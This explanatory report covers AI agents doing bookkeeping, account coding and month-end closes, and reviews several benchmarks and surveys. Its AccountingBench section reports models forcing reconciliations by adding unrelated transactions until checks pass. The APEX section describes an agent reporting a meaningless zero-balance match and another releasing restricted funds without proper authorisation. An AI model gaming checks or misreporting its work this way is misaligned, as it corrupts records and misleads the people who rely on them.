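# AI agents in business finance: how far their bookkeeping, forecasts and payments can be trusted

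## How businesses keep books, forecast cash and pay bills, and what AI agents now do

A company's finance team keeps its accounting records, forecasts how much cash it will hold and pays its bills. Around 2025, companies began giving some of this work to AI agents. An agent is a language model that works through a task in repeated steps, using tools such as accounting software or a bank connection. How far a company can trust an agent depends on what counts as a mistake in this work and whether anybody would notice one.

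### Double entry and the monthly close

Most businesses keep their books by double entry. An account is a running record of one kind of item, such as money in the bank, money owed to suppliers or spending on software. Every transaction goes into at least two accounts, as a debit in one and a credit in another, and the debits must equal the credits. A debit raises an asset or a cost and lowers a debt. A credit does the reverse, and also raises income. When a company buys €50 of printer paper with its bank card, the bookkeeper debits office supplies by €50 and credits the bank account by €50. This dated record is called a journal entry, and the ledger holds all such entries, sorted by account.

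Bookkeepers may post transactions only to accounts on the company's own list, called the chart of accounts. Choosing the right account for a transaction is called account coding. The right choice depends on the company, so a newcomer has to learn its conventions. For example, a design tool can correctly go under "software" at one company and "marketing" at another.

Accounts are meant to show the income and costs of each period, but cash often moves in a different period. A company that uses electricity in January and gets the bill in March still records the cost in January. It does this with an accrual, an entry that records income or a cost in the period it belongs to, regardless of when cash moves. Paying in advance requires the opposite adjustment. The company first records what it has bought as an asset, called a prepaid expense, and then records part of that asset as a cost each month.

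Reconciliation means comparing two records of the same thing and explaining every difference. Suppose the ledger shows €50,000 in the bank on 31 January and the bank statement shows €52,300. If the ledger recorded a €2,300 payment that afternoon and the bank processed it the next morning, the timing explains the difference. In the month-end close, the finance team reconciles its accounts, books the accruals, reviews the results for anything odd and then locks the period. Managers, lenders and tax authorities rely on the resulting figures.

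### One invoice from arrival to payment

For example, a software supplier bills a company €12,000 for a year's subscription from 1 January, plus €2,400 of value-added tax (VAT). VAT is a sales tax that a registered business can usually reclaim, so it is not a cost for this company. The invoice is due on 31 January.

Bookkeeping starts with pre-accounting, in which someone collects the invoice, reads off the supplier, dates and amounts, and codes it before anything becomes a final entry. The most important detail here is the service period, which may be in small type below the total.

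| Date | Event | Debit | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January | Invoice arrives | Prepaid expenses €12,000; recoverable VAT €2,400 | Accounts payable €14,400 |
| 31 January | One month of the subscription becomes a cost | Software expense €1,000 | Prepaid expenses €1,000 |
| 31 January | Company pays the supplier | Accounts payable €14,400 | Bank €14,400 |

The €1,000 release repeats every month until December, when the prepaid balance reaches zero. The cash forecast, a schedule of the money the company expects to receive and pay out, must instead show the full €14,400 leaving the bank at the end of January and a €2,400 benefit later, when the company reclaims the VAT. The invoice reduces January's profit by €1,000 but the bank balance by €14,400, so the company can't take its cash forecast directly from its profit figures.

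If the bookkeeper misses the service period and debits the whole €12,000 to software expense on 1 January, the entry still balances, at €14,400 on each side. The payment is the same, so the bank reconciliation and the supplier's statement still agree with the books. But January's cost is €11,000 too high, and the cost in each of the next eleven months is €1,000 too low. The annual total is still right if the company's financial year ends in December, but if it ends in March, €9,000 of cost falls in the wrong year. A manager who multiplies January's software cost by twelve will budget €144,000 for something that costs €12,000.

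### Agents, harnesses and levels of autonomy

An agent given this invoice would work through roughly the same steps. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (Dhanyamraju, Raghav and Lee, 2026) describes agents as language models that observe an environment, reason about goals and call tools. The model receives the invoice and a list of tools for searching the supplier's past invoices, looking up the chart of accounts and creating an entry. It requests one tool, gets the result and decides what to do next, repeating this until it finishes or reaches a limit.

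The harness is the software around the model that supplies its tools, limits and instructions and carries out its requests. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, explains in *Demystifying evals for AI agents* that anyone who tests an agent tests the model and the harness together. A model's good score in one harness therefore may not carry over to an accounting product that uses the same model. Anthropic also distinguishes an agent's closing message from the outcome. If an agent says it has booked a flight, the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. Similarly, if an agent says it has entered an invoice, the outcome is whether the invoice is in the ledger.

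The harness also largely settles the level of autonomy, that is, how far an agent goes by itself. There are four levels:

- **Suggests.** The agent proposes "prepaid expenses" and the bookkeeper makes the entry.
- **Drafts.** The agent prepares the whole entry, with the twelve monthly releases, and a person checks and posts it.
- **Acts after approval.** The agent posts the entry or sends the payment itself, but only once an authorised person has agreed.
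- **Acts alone.** The agent posts or pays, and staff see the result afterwards, if they look.

Current products work at different points across these levels, and a single product can span more than one. Ciaran Cosgrave, who runs the agent consultancy Nearform, gives a clear example of drafting in *Four AI agent use cases for finance teams* (2026), published by ICAEW, the accountancy body for England and Wales. The agent he describes matches thousands of invoices to purchase orders and delivery receipts, picks out the ones that fail to match and drafts the query to the supplier. The accountant deals with the exceptions. In October 2026 the finance platform BILL announced agent features that answer questions in a chat, organise incoming documents and help guard against payment errors, according to Bramwell's *BILL Unveils New Agentic Capabilities for Finance Teams* (2026). An answer in a chat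 is only a suggestion, but filing a document is a small action. Financial Cents, which makes software for accounting firms, lets each firm decide how much the agents handle on their own, according to O'Bannon's *Financial Cents Launches AI Agents to Eliminate Accounting Busywork* (2026).

Large suppliers now favour many narrow agents over one general bookkeeper. SAP, whose software runs the ledgers of many big companies, refers to more than 200 specialised agents. Dhanyamraju and colleagues at SAP argue that for agents to work autonomously in a company, they need permission boundaries, checks on outputs, and fixed procedures to fall back on when something fails, as well as a capable model.

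### Right once and right every time

A language model can produce different results each time it runs the same task, so one successful demonstration proves little. Evaluators run each task several times and report three measures. Pass@1 is the share of single attempts that succeed. Pass@k is the share of tasks the agent gets fully right at least once in k attempts. Pass^k, pronounced "pass hat k", is the share it gets fully right in all k attempts. *τ-bench* (2024), a test of customer-service agents, introduced pass^k for work that calls for consistency.

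Suppose an agent does a task right 90% of the time, and suppose the runs are independent, so that one failure makes the next neither more nor less likely. Over eight runs:

- pass@8 = 1 − 0.1⁸, or 99.999999%
- pass^8 = 0.9⁸, or about 43%

An agent that books most monthly entries correctly can still make an error in most full years. If it has a 90% chance of booking each monthly release of the software subscription correctly, it has a 28% chance of getting all twelve right. At 99% per month the chance is 89%, which still leaves about one subscription in nine with an error somewhere in the year.

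Nobody knows an agent's true success rate in advance, so *τ-bench* estimates these measures from recorded runs. If c of n runs of a task succeeded, pass^k for that task is C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. This is the share of groups of k runs in which every run succeeded. With nine successes in ten runs and k = 2, both runs succeeded in 36 of the 45 pairs, so pass^2 is 80%. The benchmark's score is the average of pass^k over all its tasks.

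Pass@k suits work in which someone can easily recognise a successful attempt. A programmer can let an agent try five times, run the tests and keep the version that passes. Bookkeeping seldom has such a test, because the wrong entry for the subscription balances just as well as the right one. Repeated attempts can also record the same debt twice or pay it twice. Benchmark software restores the records before each new attempt, but a company can't reset its bank account. Pass^k is therefore the more useful figure for work that recurs every month.

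The assumption of independence is questionable, however. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran 507 simulated business workflows 20 times each. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of single attempts and got 47.5% of the tasks right all 20 times. If the runs had been independent, with equal odds on every task, that second figure would have been about 0.03%. Instead, failures clustered on particular tasks. For a finance team, much of the routine work may come out right month after month, but an agent that mishandles one annual subscription will quite possibly mishandle the next one in the same way. Running it again would then repeat the wrong answer and make it look better supported.

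### How many finance teams use agents

The available surveys come mostly from companies with something to sell, and they measure different things. The most useful one on levels of autonomy is by Forrester, a research and consulting firm, which surveyed 1,279 finance decision-makers across 11 markets in early 2026. Airwallex, which sells payment and finance software, paid for it. On average, respondents said that AI supports simple or pre-configured tasks in 63% of core finance workflows and runs 11% of workflows with minimal human input. They expected the 11% to rise to 16% within a year. These figures are shares of workflows, not companies, and "AI" here includes more than agents.

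KPMG's *Global AI in Finance 2026* (2026) is better evidence of the share of companies using agents, because KPMG, which sells audit and advice, asked about agents separately from other AI. Of 1,013 senior leaders who answered in March 2026, 53% said their finance function was already scaling agents or had gone further. All the respondents work at companies with revenues of at least $250 million, and technology and financial firms make up 58% of the sample. KPMG warns that this mix raises the headline figures. An ordinary manufacturer or wholesaler is probably well behind.

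Some figures are much higher and others much lower. CFO Dive reported a survey for Maximor, a vendor of AI for finance, in which 88% of chief financial officers (CFOs) said they used at least one agentic tool. Accounting Today's *AI agents managing 25-75% of finance and accounting tasks for many CFOs* reports that 27% in Maximor's data said agents managed between half and three-quarters of their accounting and finance tasks. That is hard to reconcile with Forrester's 11%, unless "managed" includes a lot of work that people then check. The lower figures come from *The State of AI in Accounting* (2026) by Accounting Seed, an accounting software vendor. It surveyed just 128 people and found that 63% of finance teams were exploring AI tools but only 16% had put AI of any kind into day-to-day accounting.

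Surveys about AI in general give a rough upper limit on how many finance teams use AI agents. The research firm Gartner (2025) found that 59% of finance functions used some form of AI in mid-2025, up from 58% a year earlier and 37% in 2023. The consulting firm Protiviti put the figure at 77% in its *2026 Global Finance Trends Survey Report* (2026), but found that only 14% of finance groups used AI under a defined strategy. Among AI users in that survey, 76% applied it to financial forecasting and 40% to managing cash flow.

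Use of agents has clearly grown, though differences in wording make it impossible to calculate a growth rate. In September 2025 the payments news and research company PYMNTS reported in *CFOs That Already Love Gen AI Are Most Ready for Agentic Applications* that nearly 7% of CFOs at large US companies had agents in live finance work and another 5% were running pilots.

Willingness to give up control has grown less. For *Finance Trends*, the consulting firm Deloitte surveyed 1,434 finance leaders in spring 2026 at companies with revenues of $1 billion or more. It found that 77% were comfortable with agents making some decisions autonomously, but only 14% were comfortable with full autonomy for more critical decisions. Medius (2026), which sells software for paying suppliers, found that 90% of finance executives keep a threshold above which a person must approve, however accurate the AI. None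 of these surveys sorts companies by the four levels, but the answers suggest that most agents in finance still draft, or act after approval, and that AI handles about one workflow in nine alone.

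## Reading documents and assigning transactions to accounts

In pre-accounting, the work done before the €12,000 software subscription can be recorded, an agent finds the invoice, extracts its fields, identifies the supplier, matches the invoice to a line on the bank statement, chooses the account and tax treatment, and flags whatever is missing. A mistake at any step can reach the ledger, but some mistakes are much easier to notice than others.

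### From a missing invoice to a coded transaction

Suppliers email their invoices, leave them in customer portals or hand over paper receipts, and employees forget to pass them on. Payhawk, which sells an agent that fetches invoices from suppliers' websites, reports that 21.4% of online payments still lacked an invoice after six weeks, compared with 6.5% of payments in shops. Toot, an AI bookkeeper for small British companies, searches the owner's Gmail account, where one purchase can leave an order confirmation, a card receipt and a VAT invoice. The company generally needs the VAT invoice to reclaim the tax, so an agent that picks the order confirmation may record the right amount but leave the company without evidence for its claim.

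Next the agent extracts the fields, such as the invoice number, date, tax and total. *Multi-Modal Vision vs. Text-Based Parsing* (Berghaus, Berger and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on three public sets of documents and counted a field as right only if it matched the answer almost character for character. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got 96.5% of fields right on clean, computer-generated invoices, 92.7% on scanned invoices and 87.5% on scanned receipts. The scanned invoices had seven key fields each, so if errors were independent, a model with 92.7% accuracy would read all seven correctly on only 59% of invoices. Newer models probably do better. Accuracy also depends on how the model receives the page. When the researchers first converted the receipts to text with a separate program, no model got more than 47% of fields right.

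On the clean invoices, models were least accurate on the IBAN, the international bank account number to which the buyer sends the money. They confused zero with the letters O and U. An IBAN contains two check digits, so ordinary software can catch most misreadings, but dates and service periods have no such protection. IBM describes a common safeguard in which the software sends a person any fields that the model can't read confidently. That helps with a smudged receipt, but it doesn't catch confident misreadings.

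The agent must then work out who the supplier is. A bank statement often shows an abbreviation or a payment processor's name, which may look nothing like the legal name on the invoice. If the agent creates a second record for an existing supplier, it loses the link to that supplier's past coding, and the software may not detect duplicate invoices. If it confuses two suppliers, it may apply one's coding to the other. It may also accept a fake invoice in a real supplier's name.

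Matching an invoice to a line on a bank statement is easy when one payment of an unusual amount settles one invoice. It is harder when a payment covers several invoices, when the bank has converted the amount from another currency, or when a supplier charges the same sum every month and several invoices match the payment. Timing also causes problems. Northeastern University's *Inside the Noise* (2026) gives the example of an invoice that a supplier sends on 1 February and the customer pays on 2 March. The supplier prepares its next invoice on 1 March, before the money arrives, so that invoice may still include February's amount. An agent that books the full total would record the February debt twice.

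The document often doesn't contain enough information to choose the account. "Workshop" on an invoice could mean a training session or a building. Northeastern University also describes invoices that make sense only to someone who took part in a phone call or has read the contract, for example because the contract grants a rebate that the invoice leaves out. An agent can also get the tax wrong. Under the reverse charge, which applies to many services that businesses buy from abroad, the supplier charges no VAT and the buyer reports it instead. An agent that sees no VAT on the invoice may wrongly conclude that there is none to report. *AI Bookkeeping in Germany 2026*, a guide by Diana from the bookkeeping vendor Norman, lists the reverse charge among the things AI tools still often get wrong.

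Finally, the agent flags missing documents. In a sample month on Toot's website, the agent has matched invoices from OpenAI and Anthropic, warned about a £1,299 payment to Apple that has no invoice, and marked a 77p bank charge as not needing one. If it warned about every bank charge, the bookkeeper would soon ignore the warnings. But it is worse if an agent fills the gap itself, perhaps by attaching a similar invoice from another month, because the transaction then looks finished and nobody has a reason to check it again.

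### What structured invoices remove

Agents don't need to do much of this reading if the supplier sends a structured invoice, which is a data file with a label for every field. IBM's examples are XML and EDIFACT files, which software can read without text recognition. The two common formats in Germany are XRechnung, which is only a data file, and ZUGFeRD, which combines the data with a PDF that people can read. Since January 2025, German businesses have had to be able to receive such invoices from each other.

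Structured invoices remove nearly all the reading errors that Berghaus and colleagues measured. They also make the supplier easier to identify, because its VAT number and bank details have their own fields. The service period can have a field too, and if the supplier fills it in, an agent doesn't have to find it in small type below the total.

The buyer still has to choose the account for an XML invoice, because the supplier doesn't usually know whether its customer treats a design tool as software or as marketing. A rebate agreed by phone won't appear in an XML invoice any more than in a paper one. The buyer's software can also read the invoice correctly and still record a wrong figure, because the supplier entered it wrong. Restaurants, taxi drivers and many foreign websites will probably keep issuing paper receipts and PDFs for years.

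### Crypto Accounting Bench

The most detailed evidence on assigning transactions to accounts comes from companies that hold crypto-assets. *Crypto Accounting Bench* (Khattab, Khattab and Ibrahem, 2026) tested 12 models on 118 transactions from the ledgers of seven organisations. For each transaction, the models had to reconstruct the journal entry that the organisation had posted. All three researchers work at Entendre Finance.

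For each transaction, the models received the date, quantities and values, the wallet and legal entity involved, the available evidence about the other party, some history of the recurring pattern and the organisation's full chart of accounts. The median task offered 569 accounts. The 118 recorded entries used only 141 different accounts, so almost every account on offer was wrong for any given task. The models ran at their highest reasoning settings and could use a command line for up to 12 turns. Each model tried every task three times, for a total of 4,248 attempts.

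A separate model, GPT-5.5, graded each attempt on six criteria. For transfers, fees, income and expenses, half the marks depended on the general treatment and the deciding account, the one that carries the main accounting decision. The other half depended on the other account, the debit and credit sides, the amounts and completeness. Ordinary software also checked, among other things, that the entry balanced and had the same structure as the recorded entry. An attempt passed only if it earned full marks and cleared every check.

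| Model | Average score | Tasks passed at least once in three attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 77.4% | 52.5% |
| Fable 5 | 77.4% | 54.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 77.1% | 56.8% |
| Grok 4.6 | 76.3% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.0% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 75.9% | 50.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75.7% | 47.5% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 75.6% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.5 | 75.3% | 48.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 74.3% | 45.8% |
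| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 72.8% | 46.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 71.9% | 47.5% |

The models' scores are so close that their ranking means little. Price also made little difference. An attempt cost between $0.02 and $0.45, and the most expensive model did not rank first.

The average score overstates the models' ability because it gives so much partial credit. When the researchers replaced every amount in correct entries with 999.99, the entries still scored 85% or 90% on most kinds of transaction. The pass rate is stricter, but it is a pass@3 figure, so it counts a task as passed if any of three attempts succeeds.

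In the published counts, 1,917 of the 4,248 attempts earned full marks, but 92 of those failed a check, so 43% of attempts passed. On average, a model passed 49.8% of the tasks at least once in three attempts. If failures had been spread randomly, that share would have been about 81%, so here too they clustered on particular tasks. The counts also imply that the average model passed between 29% and 40% of tasks in all three attempts.

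### Why the amounts were right and the accounts wrong

Khattab and colleagues also compared individual parts of the entries, using each model's best attempt at each task. On average, the amounts matched the recorded entry in 97.8% of cases, but the deciding account matched in only 56.3%. The models could copy most amounts from the task or work them out from the other lines. They got debit and credit right in 98.1% of cases, since they could usually tell which was which by whether the asset had entered or left the wallet. But the transaction doesn't include the deciding account, so the model has to infer it from how the company organises its books.

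For example, two receipts of the same stablecoin, a crypto token designed to keep a fixed value, can look identical but belong to the gain accounts of two different trading strategies. In 22 tasks, the asset moved between two companies in the same group. The model had to identify that the wallets belonged to different companies and then determine whether one owed the other money. Scores were lowest where the company had the most choice, averaging 67.5% for income and expenses and 68.1% for intercompany transfers, compared with 87.5% for fees.

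The deciding account was wrong in 1,997 attempts, while an amount was wrong in only 198. Models often identified the kind of transaction correctly but chose a generic account where the company used a specific one. This is like posting a design tool to "general expenses" when the company has an account for design software. Such an entry has the right number of lines and still balances. Every task included some history of the recurring pattern, although the researchers withheld any label that identified the correct account. Models evidently do not always use the relevant evidence they are given.

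However, the recorded entry is debatable as an answer key because it is what the organisation posted, and no independent auditor confirmed it for the benchmark. If the original bookkeeper chose the wrong account, a model loses marks for choosing the right one. Sometimes two treatments are defensible. Khattab and colleagues cite research showing that US public companies accounted for crypto-assets in widely different ways between 2013 and 2022. An attempt could also fail for combining two recorded postings into one with the same net amount.

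Still, much of the purpose of account coding is to follow the company's own practice. A manager who compares this year's software spending with last year's needs the same kinds of cost in the account both times. The 56.3% is best read as how often models matched company practice. They probably chose a defensible account more often than that.

Models score higher on invented companies. DualEntry, an accounting software vendor, tests models on 101 short accounting tasks, 13 of which ask for the right account for a bank transaction. The best overall score is now 91.1%, up from 77.3% in an earlier round, which Accounting Today covered in *Generalist AI gets a C+ in accounting*. In that round, a model could score 92% on choosing accounts but only 30% to 40% on complete journal entries. Invented companies are probably easier because the model doesn't have to infer habits built up over years.

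### A VAT return that was seven pence out

Vineyard Finance, the company behind Toot, got a much more encouraging result in a test it published in July 2026. One founder had prepared the company's VAT return by hand in April, and another had checked it. A model then did the bookkeeping from the same records. It made some mistakes, but its VAT refund figure differed from the founders' by only 7 pence.

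However, the founders had done more of the work than the model. They had found the invoices and worked out circumstances that neither the bank feed nor the invoices explained. The model received the invoices ready to use and the circumstances as written notes. The test therefore left out finding documents and working out much of the missing context, which are among the hardest parts of pre-accounting. Vineyard has since given the search to another agent, but the founder who prepared the return still checks everything that agent finds.

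The size of the refund is also a weak test of coding. A VAT return adds up the tax on all the company's sales and purchases, so errors in opposite directions cancel out. Many coding errors don't affect the refund. A laptop that costs £1,200 including VAT normally gives the same £200 reclaim whether the agent calls it computer equipment or office supplies. Missing a reverse charge usually doesn't change the refund either, because most businesses report and reclaim that VAT in the same return, but the return would still contain wrong figures. A single return from one start-up, tested by the people who sell the product, also isn't enough to establish an error rate.

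### General models and specialised classifiers

A specialised classifier is built for one sorting job, here assigning transactions to accounts. The main comparison with general models comes from Digits, which sells such a classifier as part of its accounting software. *Beyond the AI Hype* (Hapke, Pu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on 17,792 transactions from more than 100 small businesses, all Digits customers. The median business had 66 categories in its chart of accounts, far fewer than the crypto organisations had. None of the 19 general models exceeded 73% accuracy, while Digits' system reached 93.5%.

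The comparison favoured Digits. The general models received only a short description, an amount, the account on the other side of the entry and a list of categories. In one example, they had to categorise a $44.80 Uber charge made on a company credit card. Digits' system could also use information about each business and how that business had coded similar transactions before. Accountants reviewed every transaction, but if Digits' software had suggested some of the original categories, the accountants may have tended to keep them, which would bias the answer key towards Digits.

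Hapke and colleagues also paid 12 accountants and final-year accounting students to classify 2,000 of the transactions, with three people classifying each one. They were right 79.1% of the time, against 78.8% for the best general model on the same transactions. But they had no more information than the models did, so this doesn't measure how accurate a bookkeeper who knows the client would be. For 10.4% of the transactions, all three people chose different categories, so some evidently can't be coded with confidence from a bank description.

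Telling the models to reason for longer improved accuracy only a little. GPT-5.2 went from 64.2% without reasoning to 70.3% at its highest setting, and Gemini 3 Flash went from 71.6% to 72.1%. At two of its settings, GPT-5.2 never returned a category that wasn't on the list, but it chose the wrong one about 30% of the time. A check that the account exists is easy to program, but it won't catch these errors.

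Digits' *Frontier Models Now Beat Human Accountants* reports a newer round that used 2,000 transactions from four businesses. An independent panel of accountants set the correct answers. Digits' system scored 97.8% and the best general model 81%. Insightful Accountant's *Digits releases latest edition of their Beyond the AI Hype benchmark* reports that five of the 13 general models beat the human accountants. The best general model rose to 87% when Digits gave it extra instructions and tools. Digits mentions past transactions, business rules and search as ways to add context, but doesn't report how much each one helped.

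Digits found that the enhanced set-ups behind that improvement ran 5 to 22 times slower and used 8 to 19 times more resources than a simple request. Digits has an obvious interest in this result, but a general model does have to do extra work, because it must read the company's history before it can use it. The published tests don't show how much of Digits' remaining lead comes from better use of that history and how much from the classifier itself. A buyer could find out by giving both systems the same past transactions and testing them on the company's next month.

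### Consistent errors, company history and a coding policy

Suppose a company pays €400 a month for a design tool and codes it as software. If an agent posts May's payment to travel, software costs fall by €400 that month and travel costs rise by €400. Someone who compares May with April has a good chance of noticing the change. Now suppose the agent posts the payment to marketing every month from January. Both accounts stay steady, so no month stands out. By December, €4,800 is in the wrong account, and the company may use the wrong figures for next year's budget.

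Running the agent again will probably repeat such an error, and a reviewer who looks up how the company coded the last few payments will find the same coding. The error is easiest to see when the agent first codes a payment to a supplier, or in the first month after it takes over from a person. A company can list the accounts it used for each supplier before and after the agent took over and ask about every difference.

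A company's past transactions help an agent assign new ones because they show conventions that don't appear on the invoice. If the last eleven payments to a supplier were recorded as software, the twelfth probably should be too. But an agent that follows past entries also repeats old mistakes. Past entries don't help with a new supplier, and they can mislead the agent when an existing supplier starts selling something different.

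A written coding policy covers some of these cases by giving the rule and the reason for it. For example, it might assign design tools to marketing if only the marketing team uses them and to software otherwise, or treat equipment costing more than €1,000 as an asset. It can also list the facts an agent must ask for, such as who attended a restaurant meal. A reviewer can then compare an entry with the rule as well as with last month's entry, and two accountants who disagree about an account can use the policy to decide. When someone corrects the agent, they should add the reason to the policy as well as fixing the ledger, or the agent may well repeat the mistake next month.

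## Posting entries and closing the monthly books

After an agent codes a month's invoices and bank transactions, someone still has to turn them into final figures. An agent that handles this month-end close must post entries that don't come from an invoice, such as accruals, and explain differences between records. Errors in this work can last longer than a miscoded receipt because each month's books start from the previous month's closing balances.

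### How a January mistake reaches March

To close January at the company with the €12,000 software subscription, the agent first checks that the ledger contains all of January's transactions and none of February's. It reconciles the ledger's bank balance with the bank statement, and the total owed to suppliers with the list of unpaid invoices. It finds the subscription in the schedule of prepaid expenses and records €1,000 of it as a January expense. It also estimates costs whose bills haven't arrived yet. Finally, it compares the month with the budget and with earlier months, investigates large differences and hands the result to the person who locks the period.

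Income and cost accounts start again from zero each financial year. Accounts for what a company owns or owes do not. For each of them:

closing balance = opening balance + increases − decreases

An error in January's closing balance is therefore also an error in February's opening balance, and it stays there until somebody corrects it.

Leaving VAT aside, suppose the company uses electricity in January and doesn't expect the bill until March. The agent estimates the cost at €3,000, debits that amount to electricity and credits it to accrued expenses, an account for debts that have no bill yet. The March bill is €3,100. The agent should debit accrued expenses by €3,000 to clear the estimate, debit electricity by the remaining €100 and credit accounts payable by €3,100.

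An agent that has lost track of the January estimate will probably debit the whole €3,100 to electricity. The entry balances, the company pays the right amount and the bank reconciliation agrees. But the books now show €6,100 of cost for €3,100 of electricity, and a €3,000 debt that the company doesn't owe remains on them in April and every later month. By September the cause is hard to find. If another mistake has made the same account €2,500 too low, the accountant sees a difference of only €500 and may not pursue it.

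### A year of one company's books

Penrose, an AI company in New York, measured this build-up in *AccountingBench* (2025). It gave language models a year of financial records from a real software company, had them close the books month by month, and compared the results with those of a US-licensed certified public accountant (CPA). The strongest models were more than 95% accurate in the first few months but fell below 85% later in the year.

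Accuracy can fall over the year even if the model works as well in autumn as in spring, because uncorrected errors accumulate. If each month adds errors worth 1% of the balances, all in the same direction, and nobody removes them, the December balances are 12% out. But the later months also get harder, because the model has to explain old differences along with new ones.

When two balances didn't agree, some models stopped trying to explain the difference and brought in unrelated transactions until it disappeared and the check passed. Accountants call this kind of unsupported fix a forced reconciliation.

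Suppose an agent records a customer's €600 payment twice, so that the ledger shows €600 more in the bank than the statement does. The right correction is to reverse the second entry. An agent working only to make the balances match could instead post €600 of bank charges. The bank balance would then be right, but the books would include a cost that never existed. The customer's account would also still understate what the customer owes by €600, so the company might fail to collect a real debt. Leaving the €600 difference open would have been better, because the accountant could then see that something was wrong.

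AccountingBench covered only one company, and AI developers have since replaced the models it tested several times, so its percentages aren't reliable estimates of today's error rates. Its design is still valuable because each model had to continue from its own earlier work.

### Ten invented companies at month-end

In July 2026, Benchek, Bennett and colleagues published *APEX-Accounting*, a much broader test of nine models on 160 tasks from the monthly close. The researchers work at Mercor, which sells AI developers tests and data written by professionals, and at Ramp, which sells finance software.

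The tasks are set in ten invented companies, with each company's records shown as they stood at the end of a month. Every company has its own chart of accounts, earlier balances and accounting system, along with spreadsheets, PDFs and other files. The 42 accounting experts who built the test planted contradictions and traps in the files. These experts had a median of 11 years' experience, and about half had worked at a Big Four accounting firm. The agent gets a short request like one a manager might send. It usually includes no file names, and no explanation of methods a competent accountant would know. The agent has to find and read an average of 7.5 files per task.

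The experts also wrote a rubric for each task, listing an average of 13.7 points that a correct answer must contain. A separate model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, marks each point as met or not met. Three experts also marked 1,687 points, and the model's marks matched the majority's 97.1% of the time. Each of the nine models attempted every task eight times, for a total of 11,520 attempts.

A published sample task, set in an eleventh company, illustrates the difficulty. The company is a law firm that pays some costs for its clients and recovers the money later. It should record these costs as an asset because it expects to be repaid. The agent had to reconcile the firm's list of client costs with the ledger and find any that the firm had recorded incorrectly.

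Muse Spark 1.1, a model from Meta, found a balance of zero in both places and reported that they agreed. It also corrected the label on $2,950 of costs. But the balances agreed because both left out $23,500 of contract attorney fees, which the firm had booked as an expense instead of in the asset account. The model had retrieved the bills but never opened the document that set out which costs the firm could recover.

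The agent's answer met 11 of the 24 grading points listed in Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting*. Three of the 24 require only the two zero balances and the difference between them, so an agent can earn part of its score by reporting a meaningless match.

### Partly right, seldom completely right

| Model | Rubric points met | Pass@1 | Pass@8 | Pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 56.4% | 9.5% | 20.1% | 1.9% |
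| Muse Spark 1.1 | 52.6% | 7.7% | 21.5% | 1.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51.5% | 8.4% | 17.9% | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 48.0% | 4.1% | 13.7% | 0.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 42.7% | 4.0% | 14.5% | 0.0% |
| Grok 4.5 | 40.8% | 4.1% | 13.8% | 0.0% |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 37.0% | 2.9% | 11.2% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.4% | 2.6% | 9.4% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 24.4% | 0.2% | 1.9% | 0.0% |

The first column is the main score, an average over three of the eight attempts. The other columns count a task only if the answer met every point in its rubric. Claude Fable 5 met the most points, but it got fewer than one task in ten completely right in a single attempt. No model got more than 2.6% of tasks, about four, right in all eight attempts (pass^8), so the ranking on that measure is mostly chance. For 93 of the 160 tasks (58%), no model produced a fully correct answer in any attempt.

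Failures clustered on particular tasks here too. If Claude Fable 5's attempts had been independent, it would have solved about 55% of the tasks at least once, but it solved only 20.1%. It was also unreliable on the tasks it did solve, succeeding on every attempt for fewer than one in ten of them.

Scores also depended on the kind of work:

| Type of task | What the agent does | Tasks | Best model's score | Average of nine models |
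|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconciliation | Compares two records and explains or corrects the differences | 61 | 59.4% | 46.2% |
| Data entry | Posts or updates transactions, bills and journal entries | 26 | 58.6% | 44.0% |
| Variance analysis | Compares results with a budget or earlier period and explains the changes | 28 | 57.2% | 46.5% |
| Schedules and accruals | Builds supporting schedules and carries the right balances into the close | 45 | 51.0% | 35.4% |

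Spreading the software subscription over twelve months and estimating the electricity bill both belong in the last row. Benchek and colleagues attribute the low scores on these tasks to the number of steps and the judgement involved. The amount of reading doesn't explain the scores, because these tasks needed slightly fewer files than the others. A weakness here is a particular problem because next month's work starts from the balances in these schedules.

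Larger budgets helped some models a lot and others hardly at all. Benchek and colleagues gave five models budgets of between $1 and $50 per task. Claude Fable 5's score rose from 11.8% at $1 to 55.2% at $50, while Muse Spark 1.1 already scored 47.2% at $1 and gained only 4.7 points. With the $50 budget, Claude Fable 5 spent an average of $32.36 per attempt and Muse Spark 1.1 spent $5.25, although their scores were within four points of each other.

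Within a single budget, models tended to score lower on the tasks where they spent more, probably because harder tasks take more work. A finance team shouldn't take a long, expensive run as a sign that the agent was careful and got the answer right, and may do better to review those runs first.

### The right documents and the wrong conclusion

The researchers took 74 low-scoring attempts by the three best models and had another model classify them by cause of failure, using categories developed with accounting experts. Faulty reasoning accounted for 53. In ten, the agent failed to find information, in eight it did not follow the request, and in three it planned badly or failed to correct itself. None failed because the agent misused a tool.

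None of the 74 failures was classed as a wrong calculation, although the researchers had a category for those. The failures therefore don't support the suggestion in Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won't replace you (yet)* that language models may be unsuited to accounting because they handle words better than numbers. The largest group, with 22 cases, was faulty conclusions from non-numerical information. Another 16 cases involved selecting or combining data incorrectly. This fits the results on crypto transactions, where models got nearly all the amounts right but often chose the wrong account.

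In one case, an organisation held $15,000 that a donor had given for a restricted purpose, and it needed the donor's written authorisation to release the money. Claude Fable 5 treated a report by the organisation's own programme director as that authorisation and released the money. In another, GPT-5.6 Sol needed the number of room-nights as a fixed base for a calculation, but reduced it to allow for out-of-order rooms. Muse Spark 1.1 allocated an amount correctly and then changed the shares. In seven of the 74 cases, the agent worked something out correctly and later dropped or contradicted it.

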